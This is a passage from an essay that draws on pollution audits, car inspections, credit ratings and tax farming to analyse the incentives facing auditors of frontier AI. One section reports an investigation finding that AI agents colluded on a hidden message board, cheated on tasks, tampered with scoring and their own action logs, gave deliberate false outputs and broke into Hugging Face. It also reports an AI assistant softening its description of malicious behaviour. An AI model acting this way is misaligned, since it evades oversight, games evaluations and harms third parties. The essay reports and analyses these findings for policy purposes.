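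- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, they also paid auditors for accuracy. The half whose readings came closest to the engineers' received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other factories kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the engineers also made surprise visits to some of these factories, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with independent measurements under both systems.

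Under the usual system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of factories met the limit for particles in chimney gases, but the engineers found that 59 per cent exceeded it. The auditors also tended to report readings slightly below the limit, which let a factory pass without looking suspiciously clean. The table shows the share of particle readings that fell between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit.

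| System | Auditors' readings | Engineers' readings |
|---|---|---|
| Factory hires the auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of readings under the usual system falsely showed a factory within the limit. The reforms cut these false passes by about 80 per cent, though the remaining gap in the table suggests that some continued.

In the first year, 9 of the 42 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and in the second year 15 of the 34 did. These firms reported higher pollution at the factories in the reformed system than at those that had hired them, so the change in reporting did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. This result is also evidence that incentives can change auditors' bias, although a one-day visit by a stranger creates weaker ties than years of work with one client.

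Factories polluted less when auditors reported more honestly. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at factories in the reformed system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the difference. Capping the most extreme readings reduced the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

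The share of factories within the legal limits barely changed, because nearly all the cleaning up was done by the dirtiest factories, which had the most to fear from the regulator. It threatened to close a factory or cut off its power in more than 70 per cent of cases when a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent when it was less than one and a half times the limit. A factory slightly over the limit therefore had little reason to care what its auditor reported. An honest AI audit will likewise change little if the developer expects no consequences from a bad result.

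Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reforms cost about $1,300 per factory and brought benefits worth about $7,300, mainly from cleaner water and air. They warn that the effects might have faded after two years, for instance if the engineers had begun to collude with the auditors.

### Which of the changes mattered?

Every factory in the reformed system got the whole package, so the experiment cannot show how much each part contributed. With only 473 factories, the researchers could not have tested the parts separately and still measured their effects reliably.

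The researchers found some evidence that the payments for accuracy mattered. Reported pollution at the factories in the reformed system drifted down during the first year, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the payments began at the start of the second. It didn't jump at the other factories. But the payments began at the same time for every auditor in the reformed system, so something else that changed then could have caused the jump. There is weaker evidence that rechecking mattered by itself. The engineers also made surprise visits to factories that hired their own auditors, and audit firms that had recently been rechecked this way began to report more accurately at other such factories.

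The researchers also doubt that every part would work alone. If factories could still choose their auditors, they could shop for a lenient one even if a central fund paid the fees. Rechecking the audits would also be a weak deterrent, because a reputation for leniency would still bring in business. An auditor who was paid more but never checked could keep the extra money without auditing more carefully. A legislature that adopted only random assignment could not assume it would get Gujarat's results.

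Parts of the package would be hard to copy in AI. The engineers could measure the same chimney again and compare the two readings. A second evaluator could rerun a test of whether a model helps with biological weapons, but no instrument can measure whether a company has "substantially complied" with its own framework, which the Illinois auditor must decide. It also takes longer to learn how a frontier developer works than to learn where a factory's outlet pipe is. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for several years where the cost of getting to know a client is high.

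AI auditors may also be more tempted than those in Gujarat to go easy on the firms that pay them, because they would depend on a handful of developers. A fully booked audit team in Gujarat had 15 clients and could lose one without much harm.

### When inspectors compete for customers

Evidence from American car inspections suggests that competition can lower standards when the customer wants to pass, although supporters of IVOs expect it to keep standards high.

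Most American states that test cars for exhaust emissions license private garages to do it. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 stations in New York State between 2007 and 2010. The state fixed the price of a test at about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages could not attract drivers by charging less. A garage earned little from the test but hoped to win the driver's repair work, which could be worth over $2,000 a year. Drivers whose cars failed were 11 per cent less likely to come back the following year.

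Garages with more rivals within 0.2 miles passed a larger share of cars. Each extra rival raised the pass rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Since 93 per cent of cars passed anyway, that meant about one more pass for every hundred cars that should have failed. The first rival had roughly three times this effect, and pass rates kept rising until a garage had five or six rivals.

Pass rates might be higher where there are more garages because cars in those areas are better maintained. To check this, Bennett and colleagues looked at stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of the police or an electricity company. These stations had no customers to lose, and their pass rates did not rise with the number of garages nearby. Competition also made little difference to the results for cars built from 2001 onwards, which had to meet a stricter rule that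 made it harder to cheat by erasing fault codes from the car's computer. It did not affect the results for luxury cars either, whose owners were less inclined to shop around. These comparisons make fraud a more convincing explanation than better-maintained cars.

Each extra rival has a small effect, perhaps partly because drivers can go further than 0.2 miles to find an easy test. Bennett and colleagues cite earlier estimates that between 20 and 50 per cent of cars that should fail emissions tests pass fraudulently. Tougher standards may not help if inspectors can manipulate the results. Pierce and Snyder found in *Discretion and manipulation by experts* that when a state tightened its limits, more than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed straight away. New York did police its garages. In 2010 it carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover checks, and it suspended or revoked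 the licences of 175 garages.

New garages reacted to competition more than established ones did. New garages with no rivals nearby were stricter than average, but their pass rates climbed steeply as the number of rivals rose. This is a bad sign for frontier AI auditing, where nearly every auditor will be new and short of clients.

The fixed price in New York suggests that capping IVOs' fees to prevent overcharging would make leniency more attractive, because IVOs would have one less way to compete. Leaving prices free did not prevent leniency in Gujarat, where auditors competed by selling cheap reports based on readings they had not taken. A single IVO would have no rival offering more lenient audits, but it could charge far more.

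Competition also seems to have affected credit rating agencies, which grade companies and governments on how likely they are to repay their debts. Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated the American market until Fitch became a serious competitor. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, found that the two incumbents then gave higher ratings and that their ratings became worse at predicting defaults. The timing of Fitch's growth was not random, so other changes in the bond market may have contributed. But if ratings had risen only because borrowers had become safer, they should not have become worse at predicting defaults.

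### When the borrower started to pay

Rating agencies originally sold their ratings to investors. Later they began to charge the issuers, the companies and governments whose bonds they rated. Moody's made this change in 1970 and S&P in 1974, according to Jiang and colleagues. During those four years, issuers paid Moody's while investors paid S&P, and both agencies often rated the same bond.

*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares S&P's and Moody's ratings of the same bonds in those years. While investors still paid S&P and issuers already paid Moody's, S&P's ratings were lower. Once issuers paid both agencies, S&P's ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The rise occurred only for bonds that promised larger fees or had lower credit quality, where an agency had the most to gain from pleasing the issuer.

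However, S&P's ratings may have risen because they became more informative. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examined the same switches and found that the agencies became better and quicker at predicting defaults, relative to agencies that investors paid. Issuers may share more private information with an agency they pay. That information might matter most for weaker borrowers, so the pattern that Jiang and colleagues found does not settle whether agencies go easy on issuers that pay them.

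The same trade-off could arise in AI. A developer may show more to an auditor it chose than to one the state imposed, and the chosen auditor could be both better informed and more lenient. The Illinois auditor's legal right of access deals with part of this problem.

Changing who pays can also replace one bias with another. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes research suggesting that rating agencies paid by investors tend to favour their clients' market positions. The bias was weaker when a company had more sophisticated investors, who could scrutinise the ratings. An AI auditor paid by the government might similarly learn to favour the conclusions officials prefer.

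### Reputation and the fear of being sued

*An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness* notes that several studies have found that who pays for ratings affects the average rating. It also sets out the usual defence of the rating agencies, which is that their whole business depends on investors' trust, so no single fee is worth risking it.

Reputation can reverse the result of the opening example. Suppose that discovery would cost the auditor $2 million in fees from other clients on top of the $1 million penalty. With a 10 per cent chance of discovery, the expected cost of lying rises to $300,000, more than the $250,000 that honesty would cost. But if the chance of discovery is only 5 per cent, the expected cost falls to $150,000 and lying is again more profitable. Reputation therefore works best where mistakes soon come to light. A bond default is unmistakable, but years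 may pass before anyone learns that an AI audit missed something.

Some evidence suggests that reputation matters in practice. Even in Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found signs that auditors known for accuracy could charge more. In *Reputation and competition* (2009), an earlier version of their study, Becker and Milbourn argue that concern for reputation helped maintain the quality of ratings when there were only two large agencies, and that Fitch's arrival weakened this effect. A firm that expects to keep most of the market for decades has more reason to protect its name than one competing for its next contract.

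The 2008 financial crisis showed the limits of this protection. Moody's and S&P had continued to dominate the market, and both later reached settlements with the American government for inflating the ratings of mortgage securities. *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) describes a common view among critics that neither reputation nor the threat of penalties deters the agencies enough. The settlements show that a rating agency can eventually have to pay for its leniency, but they came years after the inflated ratings had caused harm.

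The risk of being sued raises D in the formula, but it can deter an auditor only up to the value of the auditor's assets. A firm with $5 million goes bankrupt whether it owes $10 million or $1 billion. The FRONTIER Act would remove most of this risk for IVOs, though they could still lose their licences and reputations.

### What AI evaluators have published

AI evaluators have already published findings that developers probably did not welcome. The best-documented case involves OpenAI and the non-profit evaluator METR. In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing them on hacking tasks. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, to investigate how the agents had behaved.

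*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, used a hidden message board to help one another cheat on their tasks. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Some agents tried to tamper with the scoring system and the records of their own actions. In more than 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators examined, agents had deliberately produced false outputs, though all the examples the investigators saw were easily spotted trials.

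These findings were embarrassing for OpenAI, but they are only a moderate test of METR's independence because OpenAI had already admitted the break-in and had described the message board at a security conference three weeks before the report came out. The investigators also concluded that the agents had rarely tried to deceive humans, which was more favorable to the company.

OpenAI controlled much of the investigation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company asked the investigators to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, and they kept compromising OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The agreement also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and its plans to fix them, both of which a safety auditor would normally want to examine.

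Access was also limited. According to METR's own report (2026), three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices and received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning, but could not run the model mainly responsible for the attack. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit and invited them back twice when the data proved inadequate, which suggests that it was not simply trying to obstruct them.

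The investigators' report appeared on the same day as OpenAI's own account, which they had not seen beforehand and had no mandate to check. OpenAI could redact confidential information from their report. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. Readers cannot verify this, but METR would have risked its reputation by lying.

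METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it used an estimated $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models at the company's expense. It needed the models to read the transcripts, and the main one it used had played a small part in the attack. METR reported that an AI assistant had described one agent's malicious behaviour in misleadingly mild terms. METR deserves credit for publishing this weakness in its method.

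A commenter on LessWrong, an online forum, wrote that the investigation "cannot be called an independent report in any sense". The commenter argued that OpenAI could refuse future access or stop providing free use of its models if it disliked what the investigators wrote. METR, a non-profit that exists to examine frontier models, might fear losing access as much as a commercial auditor fears losing a client.

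Developers had a say in METR's earlier reports as well. Lucas Sato of METR said that its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 left out some long extracts of the model's reasoning and details of the assurances OpenAI had given, but that none of the redactions affected the conclusions. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models. Each company received a private report and decided which of its confidential information METR could publish, but METR says the companies had no editorial control. The public report still described dozens of incidents of misbehaviour by AI agents across the major companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

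In October 2026 METR also published a review that found several weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents (Claims Journal, *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System*, 2026).

So far, METR does not seem to have lost access because of its criticism. In October 2026, Anthropic gave METR's researchers access to internal systems similar to an employee's (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*). In November, OpenAI chose METR as one of four outside assessors to work inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice but argued that the terms fell short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. After the break-in, and with the White House asking for audits, developers had good reason to be seen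 working with a respected critic. They may be less welcoming once public attention moves elsewhere.

Three critical reports from one organisation are weak evidence about how evaluators behave in general. An evaluator that softened one report in four would still have a 42 per cent chance of producing three candid ones. Evaluation was also voluntary, so a developer that expected a damaging report could have declined to invite anyone, and outsiders might not have known. METR's record provides little evidence about commercial auditors, who will depend on developers for their income.

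## Did tax farmers gain power over the state?

Tax farmers in seventeenth-century England and France had a good deal of power because kings needed their loans, whereas the pollution auditors in Gujarat had little because they needed the factories' fees. The French monarchy came close to capture, in which a state depends so heavily on a private interest that it can no longer control that interest. However, the farmers' power also protected them from kings who often broke their word.

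### From collectors to creditors

Between 1614 and 1656, French tax farmers' loans to the king ranged from about 50 to 130 per cent of the rent they owed on their leases. Johnson and Koyama treat these figures as minimums because loan records are incomplete. Rents were rising until at least 1640, so the high ratios in those years reflect heavy borrowing rather than cheaper leases.

Lending to the king was dangerous for tax farmers. Antoine Feydeau held the leases of most of the sales and salt taxes between 1619 and 1623, and lent the king large sums. Noel Johnson describes in *The Cost of Credibility* how the Crown threatened not to repay him unless he signed an unfavourable new lease. In 1626, under pressure to lend still more, Feydeau fled the country and the king confiscated his property. Other tax farmers lost their leases early. Balla and Johnson report that this happened to 26 of the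 68 largest farms between 1598 and 1655, and to nearly two thirds of the contracts for the sales taxes.

In England, the rent of the Great Farm of the customs rose by more than half after 1604, to £172,500 a year by 1638. The Great Farm and some smaller customs farms together supplied 37 per cent of the king's revenue in 1640. James I usually borrowed the current year's rent or the next year's from the farmers, while Charles I borrowed several years' rent ahead. The Crown did not press for the highest rent it could get. The historian Robert Ashton, whom Johnson and Koyama quote, called the lost income the "price which it chose to pay" for the farmers' other services.

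Loans from the tax farmers helped Charles govern without Parliament from 1629 to 1640, when other lenders were turning him away. The farmers could change how England was governed without giving the king orders, because their money let him avoid the body that was supposed to restrain him. When Parliament regained the upper hand in 1641, it fined the farmers £150,000 for helping to raise taxes it considered illegal.

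Yet Parliament soon wanted loans from its own customs collectors. In the same year it dismissed three London aldermen as customs commissioners because they could not or would not lend it another £70,000. The commissioners were not tax farmers, so replacing a lease with direct collection did not in itself end a government's reliance on its collectors for credit.

### Why a syndicate could lend more

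In Johnson and Koyama's model, the most a tax farmer could safely lend the king equals what the king would lose by defaulting.

Suppose several farmers compete for the right to collect a tax, and the winner agrees to pay the king 160. If the king defaults on a loan from the winner halfway through the lease, a rival will take over for 5 less. No farmer can safely lend more than 5, because the king would gain by keeping any larger loan. With more bidders, the replacement would offer almost as much as the original farmer, and the safe loan would shrink towards nothing.

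Now suppose a single syndicate controls the tax and can raise 200 per lease, while the king's officials could raise only 120. The two sides split the difference, so the king gets 160 from each lease. If he defaults halfway through, the syndicate refuses to deal with him again and he has to use his officials. He loses 20 over the rest of the current lease and 40 on every later one.

The cost of default then depends on how much he cares about the future. If he values each lease at 0.8 of the one before, all the later leases together count as much as four leases today (0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 and so on). His later losses are worth 160 to him, and the total is 180. The syndicate can therefore lend him up to 180. In general, the largest safe loan is

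x = ΔV(1 + δ)/(1 − δ)

Here δ is how much the king values the next lease relative to the current one, and ΔV is a quarter of the gap between what the syndicate could raise from the tax and what the king could.

A war makes the king care more about the present. If δ falls to 0.5, the safe loan drops from 180 to 60, just when he most wants to borrow. Better officials also make him a riskier borrower. If they could raise 160 instead of 120, the safe loan would fall from 180 to 90, because he would have less to fear from the syndicate's refusal. (All these figures are invented.)

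The syndicate's threat never to deal with the king again is the weak point, because both sides could gain by making peace after a default, as Johnson and Koyama acknowledge. The French farmers did forgive some defaults.

### The General Farms at court

By the mid-eighteenth century, the Company of General Farms held about a quarter of the French Crown's long-term debt. It also sold short-term notes to the public and used the money to finance royal borrowing. The Crown defaulted on these notes in 1759, 1761 and 1770. The company did not punish the Crown, because the treasury was visibly under severe strain.

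The company reacted very differently in October 1783, when the finance minister, d'Ormesson, cancelled its lease. Holders of 30 million livres of the notes demanded their money at once, and the company refused to pay. Thirty of the farmers went to Louis XVI and explained what would happen to his finances if they defaulted on the notes. Within days the king dismissed d'Ormesson and restored the lease.

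The company had spent decades buying the favour of ministers. According to Johnson, it paid Cardinal Fleury, the chief minister from 1726, 300,000 livres for every lease signed during his time in office. It paid in six instalments, and if a minister left early, his successor received the rest, so a new minister had money to lose by quarrelling with the company. Turgot, who took charge of the finances in 1774, was the first to refuse the payment.

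The farmers also sold shares in their positions to raise capital. A list of shareholders that Turgot allowed to be published in 1776 included the king, the late king's mistress Madame du Barry, and the family of Turgot's predecessor. Many investors were much humbler. Employees above a certain rank had to deposit money with the company, and often raised it by selling shares to the public. Balla and Johnson found 33 shopkeepers and ten widows among the buyers around Caen and Rouen in 1774. An attack on the company therefore threatened the savings of people both with and without influence at court.

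Turgot ordered audits of the company and planned a partial default on the royal debt. He lost office in 1776. Many General Farmers were among his enemies, but grain riots had also weakened him. His more careful successor, Jacques Necker, reduced the number of farmers from sixty to forty in 1780, but paid each departing farmer 1.56 million livres and agreed to a law reserving future places for the sons of current members.

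Johnson argues that the company's power prevented ministers from reforming the tax system, so they added temporary taxes that became permanent. The farms' share of tax revenue fell from 40 per cent in 1753 to 30 per cent in the 1780s. But Balla and Johnson cite research that blames the deficits more broadly on the king deciding how much to spend while his subjects had enough power to resist paying for it.

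The Crown needed the farmers' knowledge as well as their money. When the Scottish financier John Law tried direct collection, he put thirty of the company's own farmers in charge of it. Johnson and Koyama write that after his financial schemes collapsed in 1720, people considered only the original members competent to take over the farms and repair the damage.

### A check on the king

Balla and Johnson put more weight on how the syndicate restrained a king who had been free to rob his creditors. Between 1681 and 1789 the syndicate lost control of the farms only once, during Law's experiment. In 1697 its members acted as a group to renegotiate the Crown's debts to them. A royal tribunal that investigated financiers in 1716 rarely punished tax farmers and was hardest on people without ties to a powerful organisation. By contrast, an investigation in the 1660s, before the syndicate formed,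 had convicted and fined many tax farmers.

The treasury also gained, with real revenue from the farms rising fourfold between 1661 and 1675 although neither trade nor tax rates grew much. Johnson attributes this to more secure leases, since a farmer will pay more for a lease he expects to keep. Better management under Louis XIV's minister Colbert could also have helped. Johnson wrote or co-wrote all three of these studies, so their agreement on the value of a united syndicate is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate teams would be.

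Ottoman tax farmers had no comparable organisation, so the sultan could ruin them one at a time. In 1714 he took back the lifetime leases in most provinces, and in 1717 he restored them at prices nearly 50 per cent higher. One to two thousand people held these leases, and another five to ten thousand were subcontractors and financiers. In France, only 88 people signed leases between 1681 and 1708. Balla and Johnson think the law mattered even more than the numbers. The French farmers could form a company that outlived its members, sold shares and limited most investors' losses, while Ottoman partnerships had no easy way to pool so much capital.

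Some Ottoman tax farmers became powerful by ignoring the sultan, even though he kept them divided. They passed their leases on to their heirs or stopped sending money to Istanbul. Ali Pasha of Yanina, a former bandit, held at least a thousand revenue estates and conducted his own foreign policy until his assassination in 1822.

Balla and Johnson do not claim that the French system was more efficient. The sultans could still make gradual reforms well into the nineteenth century, while Louis XVI could not cancel a lease. The company's power to punish a king who broke his promises also let it block a minister who wanted to change the system.

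### What could play the part of credit in AI?

AI auditors do not lend governments money, but a government that wants to check frontier AI needs access to the models, computing power to test them and people who understand them. Developers hold most of each. METR needed OpenAI's models even to investigate OpenAI's agents. Governments are also becoming the developers' customers. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

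Tax collectors had a hold over the king because they also lent him money, while an ordinary merchant who paid the salt tax had none. In AI, by contrast, the state may depend more on the companies under inspection than on the inspectors. A government could survive a quarrel with an auditor, but if it quarreled with a developer, it might lose early access to new models, technical advice and software that its own staff use every day.

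Developers also control much of what outsiders know. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September 2026 essay calling for slower progress in AI, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that the company's reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, but conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) highlights this admission. Amodei gave it as a reason to let outside evaluators work inside AI companies.

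Competition limits the developers' power, but it may help a government buy AI services without helping it much to inspect a particular developer. In Johnson and Koyama's model, a lender is weak when the ruler can turn to a rival, and AI companies have not behaved like a syndicate. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund a campaign group that opposes strict AI regulation, while Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports stronger rules. However, a ruler could use any lender's gold, while a government that wants to inspect an unreleased OpenAI model can get access only from OpenAI.

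Governments can also compel access by law, as the FRONTIER Act would. Whereas a king who forced a loan frightened off future lenders, a government that compelled access to a laboratory could do so again the following year, although the staff might be less willing to explain what they knew.

### A small world of experts

People often move between developers, evaluators and governments. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before she founded METR. Paul Christiano led a safety team at OpenAI, founded the research group that METR grew out of, and in 2024 became head of AI safety at the US government's testing body. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he became chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute. In the other direction, Rishi Sunak set up the British institute as prime minister and became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in 2025.

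These careers show where the expertise is, but not that former employees favour their old companies. METR's critical reports on OpenAI suggest that at least some do not. An inspector who hopes to join a developer may have more reason to be lenient than one who used to work for one. California's AB 1405 will not stop an auditor from taking a job with the client the day after an audit ends.

Auditors can gain power when there are too few of them. Four accounting firms, Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, audit nearly all of the largest American public companies. There were five until 2002, when Arthur Andersen collapsed after a jury convicted it of obstructing an investigation into its client Enron. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005. That same year KPMG admitted to helping clients evade tax, and prosecutors let it avoid a trial in return for $456 million and outside supervision. Many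 observers believed prosecutors did this partly because they feared reducing the market to three firms.

Louis XVI had a similar problem in 1783 because he had no ready replacement for the General Farms. A government with only a few licensed IVOs might also hesitate to close one down. The IVO would still have less leverage than the General Farms, because it could withhold little except its audits.

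### What developers have asked for

In 2024, OpenAI, Meta and trade groups including TechNet and the Chamber of Progress opposed California's SB 1047, which would have required frontier developers to undergo yearly outside audits starting in 2026. Governor Newsom vetoed it. They disliked much else in the bill, so their opposition is weak evidence of how they viewed audits.

OpenAI has since become more supportive of compulsory audits. In September 2026 its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, supported the independent audits in the FRONTIER Act, although the company backed only parts of the bill. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that this was the first time the company had backed a federal requirement for outside assessment.

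Anthropic wrote its own bill, a confidential draft that Politico obtained and published in October 2026. Under it, outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and assess developers periodically. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) explains that developers could pay the evaluators. The draft's ban on payment by results and its 72-hour deadline for reporting an imminent danger resemble the FRONTIER Act's, but it would give officials much less control over the evaluators and the models.

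Hashim (2026) points out in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The garages that tested cars in New York were licensed and charged a fixed price, but competition still made them more lenient.

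The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of a catastrophe on the scale defined in the Illinois law. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026) adds that the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. According to Hashim, the Commerce Department would also have to persuade a federal court, which would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to weigh the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the bill did not require the court to weigh the harm of not blocking the model.

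The draft would override state laws on frontier AI, including the Illinois audit requirement, and would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for safe models. Only Congress could then tighten the rules. In these respects, the draft would leave Anthropic and its rivals freer than the FRONTIER Act would. Hashim still thinks the draft is better than the FRONTIER Act on the security of AI companies, models that escape containment, and the use of AI to automate AI research.

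Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that policymakers had asked what the company's published proposals would look like as a bill. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes him as saying that the draft went to a few congressional offices and did not contain everything Anthropic wanted. Mowshowitz accepted that companies circulate what they are asking for rather than their ideal law, but worried that Congress would treat the draft as a starting point. If Cimino's account is right, lawmakers asked a company to help write the rules for its own inspection, which also shows how much they rely on developers' expertise.

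Anthropic promised to revise its draft AI safety bill after safety advocates attacked it, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Cimino said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough". The following month, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wrote that the danger depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something looks wrong.

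Hashim thinks that Anthropic was trying to protect itself from a "capricious executive branch" that had already targeted it. If so, it wanted the courts to protect it against a government that might single it out, as the French tax farmers' syndicate had protected them. The same protection would hinder an official with good reason to act. The official would have to prove to a judge that the danger was imminent, probably with evidence largely from the developer.

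## Why did states take tax collection in-house, and did it work?

The syndicates that lent money to English and French kings also gave them a reason to simplify their tax systems, which made taxes easier to collect without a syndicate. Johnson and Koyama therefore describe syndicate farming as an intermediate stage between auctioning the right to collect taxes and employing salaried officials. Their argument explains only part of the change to direct collection, because in some countries riots, moral objections or foreign creditors mattered more than the cost of collecting taxes.

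### How a syndicate could make itself replaceable

Some people could collect a tax more cheaply than others, often because they knew the area. A nobleman from Bordeaux understood the local laws on the wine trade better than one from Auvergne, so the right to tax that trade was worth more to him. In Johnson and Koyama's model, a syndicate has average costs, and the king's own officials cost as much as the most expensive private collector.

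The king can pay to standardise the system by imposing common weights and measures, making taxes more uniform and closing off ways to evade them. This lowers the average cost of collection. It also narrows the gap between the best and worst collectors, because local knowledge matters less when the rules are the same everywhere.

Suppose a tax brings in 300 before costs. The best collector spends 20 to collect it, a syndicate 100 and the king's officials 180. After standardisation they spend 10, 40 and 70. (These figures are invented, but the ones before standardisation match the earlier example, where a syndicate could raise 200 after costs and officials 120.) An auction with many bidders gives the king nearly everything the best collector can raise after costs. Bargaining with a syndicate gives him the midpoint between what the syndicate and his officials could each raise.

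| Method | King receives before | King receives after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auction | 280 | 290 | 10 |
| Syndicate | 160 | 245 | 85 |
| Officials | 120 | 230 | 110 |

If standardisation costs 50 per lease, a king who auctions leases should not pay for it. The winning bidder is already the one who copes best with the confusing local rules, so the king gains little by clearing them up. A king who bargains with a syndicate gains 35 by standardising, partly because better officials improve his bargaining position. Johnson and Koyama conclude that auctions and standardisation are substitutes, and that a ruler who relies on competition has less incentive to build a system he could run himself.

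A king who needs no loans holds auctions and leaves the rules as they are. When war forces him to borrow from his tax farmers, he turns to a syndicate, which can lend more safely than competing farmers can. He can no longer learn from rival bids what the tax is worth, so he starts to standardise the rules. This reduces the extra revenue the syndicate can raise, compared with his officials, from 80 to 30. If the king values each future lease at 0.8 of the one before, the largest loan the syndicate can safely make him falls from 180 to 67.5, which gives him much less reason to keep it.

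The last step is the least convincing, because even after standardisation the auction in the table brings in 60 more than the officials do. By the model's logic, a king who had found other lenders should have gone back to auctions, but England kept its officials. The gap would vanish if standardisation removed every difference between collectors. Real officials may also have done better than the worst private bidder, especially if they took over a well-run business. Jaaidane argues that the English Crown did this, adopting the tax farmers' methods of organisation for its own service.

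### Did kings with syndicates standardise more?

To test the model, Johnson and Koyama counted French royal orders that limited the powers of local lords over land registers, courts, tolls, forced labour, and weights and measures. A lord could set the measures on his own land, so he could raise a tax paid in goods by lengthening the foot. The number of orders jumped after 1559, when a large scheme for borrowing from outside lenders in Lyon collapsed, and again after 1661, when Colbert was merging the tax farms. The Crown couldn't simply abolish the lords' tolls, so it repeatedly demanded that the lords show written proof of their right to charge them.

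The timing fits, but Colbert was also standardising much else, including civil and criminal law and the account books merchants had to keep. He might have attacked the lords' measures even if he had never dealt with a syndicate. The count comes from a single eighteenth-century treatise on lords' rights.

Spain and the Dutch Republic, by contrast, kept their auctions and, as the model predicts, did little to standardise their taxes. In Spain, a patchwork of local taxes held back the growth of markets. Any harm to the Dutch came much later. Their tax system was the most effective in Europe in the seventeenth century, although historians think its provincial character eventually made Dutch public borrowing less flexible than England's.

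A similar problem could arise in AI. Supporters of IVOs want private verifiers to compete over methods, and a government satisfied with the results might see little need to pay for its own standard tests. It would then find it harder to compare or replace the verifiers. This is only an inference from a model of tax collection, but such a drawback of competition would be easy to overlook while the market seemed to be working.

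### England in 1671 and 1683

Historians have blamed the collapse of the English customs lease in 1671 on a quarrel between Lord Clifford, a Treasury minister, and William Bucknall, who led the new syndicate, as well as on the cost of war with the Dutch and the king's extravagance. Johnson and Koyama think the break would have come anyway, because Charles II had less to lose by dropping his tax farmers than a French king did. England had always had fewer local tolls and privileges than France, and the farmers had helped build the customs administration. Treasury reformers had also been trying since the late 1660s to free the Crown from tax farmers and goldsmith bankers.

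The Crown turned to direct collection more from necessity than by choice. It gave the new customs commissioners salaries, but its ministers spent much of the 1670s trying to arrange another lease. Thomas Osborne, who ran the Treasury from 1673 to 1678, thought it would be disastrous to give up tax farming before the Crown had found another way to borrow. The excise farmers were still lending the Crown large sums, including £250,000 in 1677. The Crown took over the excise as well in 1683.

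England stopped farming these taxes before it had solved its borrowing problem, since Parliament began to guarantee the repayment of government loans only in 1693 and the Bank of England opened in 1694. Priks argues that a government can wait for its officials to collect taxes if lenders trust it. That helps to explain why England never went back to tax farming, but it explains the timing of the change less well. Interest rates had already fallen somewhat, though, to between 6 and 12 per cent in the second half of the seventeenth century.

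Cheaper supervision fits the dates better. Priks points out that England was becoming more urban, and that businesses in towns were easier for officials to track than small producers scattered across the countryside. In 1700, 13.3 per cent of people in England and Wales lived in towns of at least 10,000, compared with 9.2 per cent in France. England also had better roads, but most of its toll roads date from the first half of the eighteenth century, after the Crown had already changed its system.

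### How the excise controlled its officers

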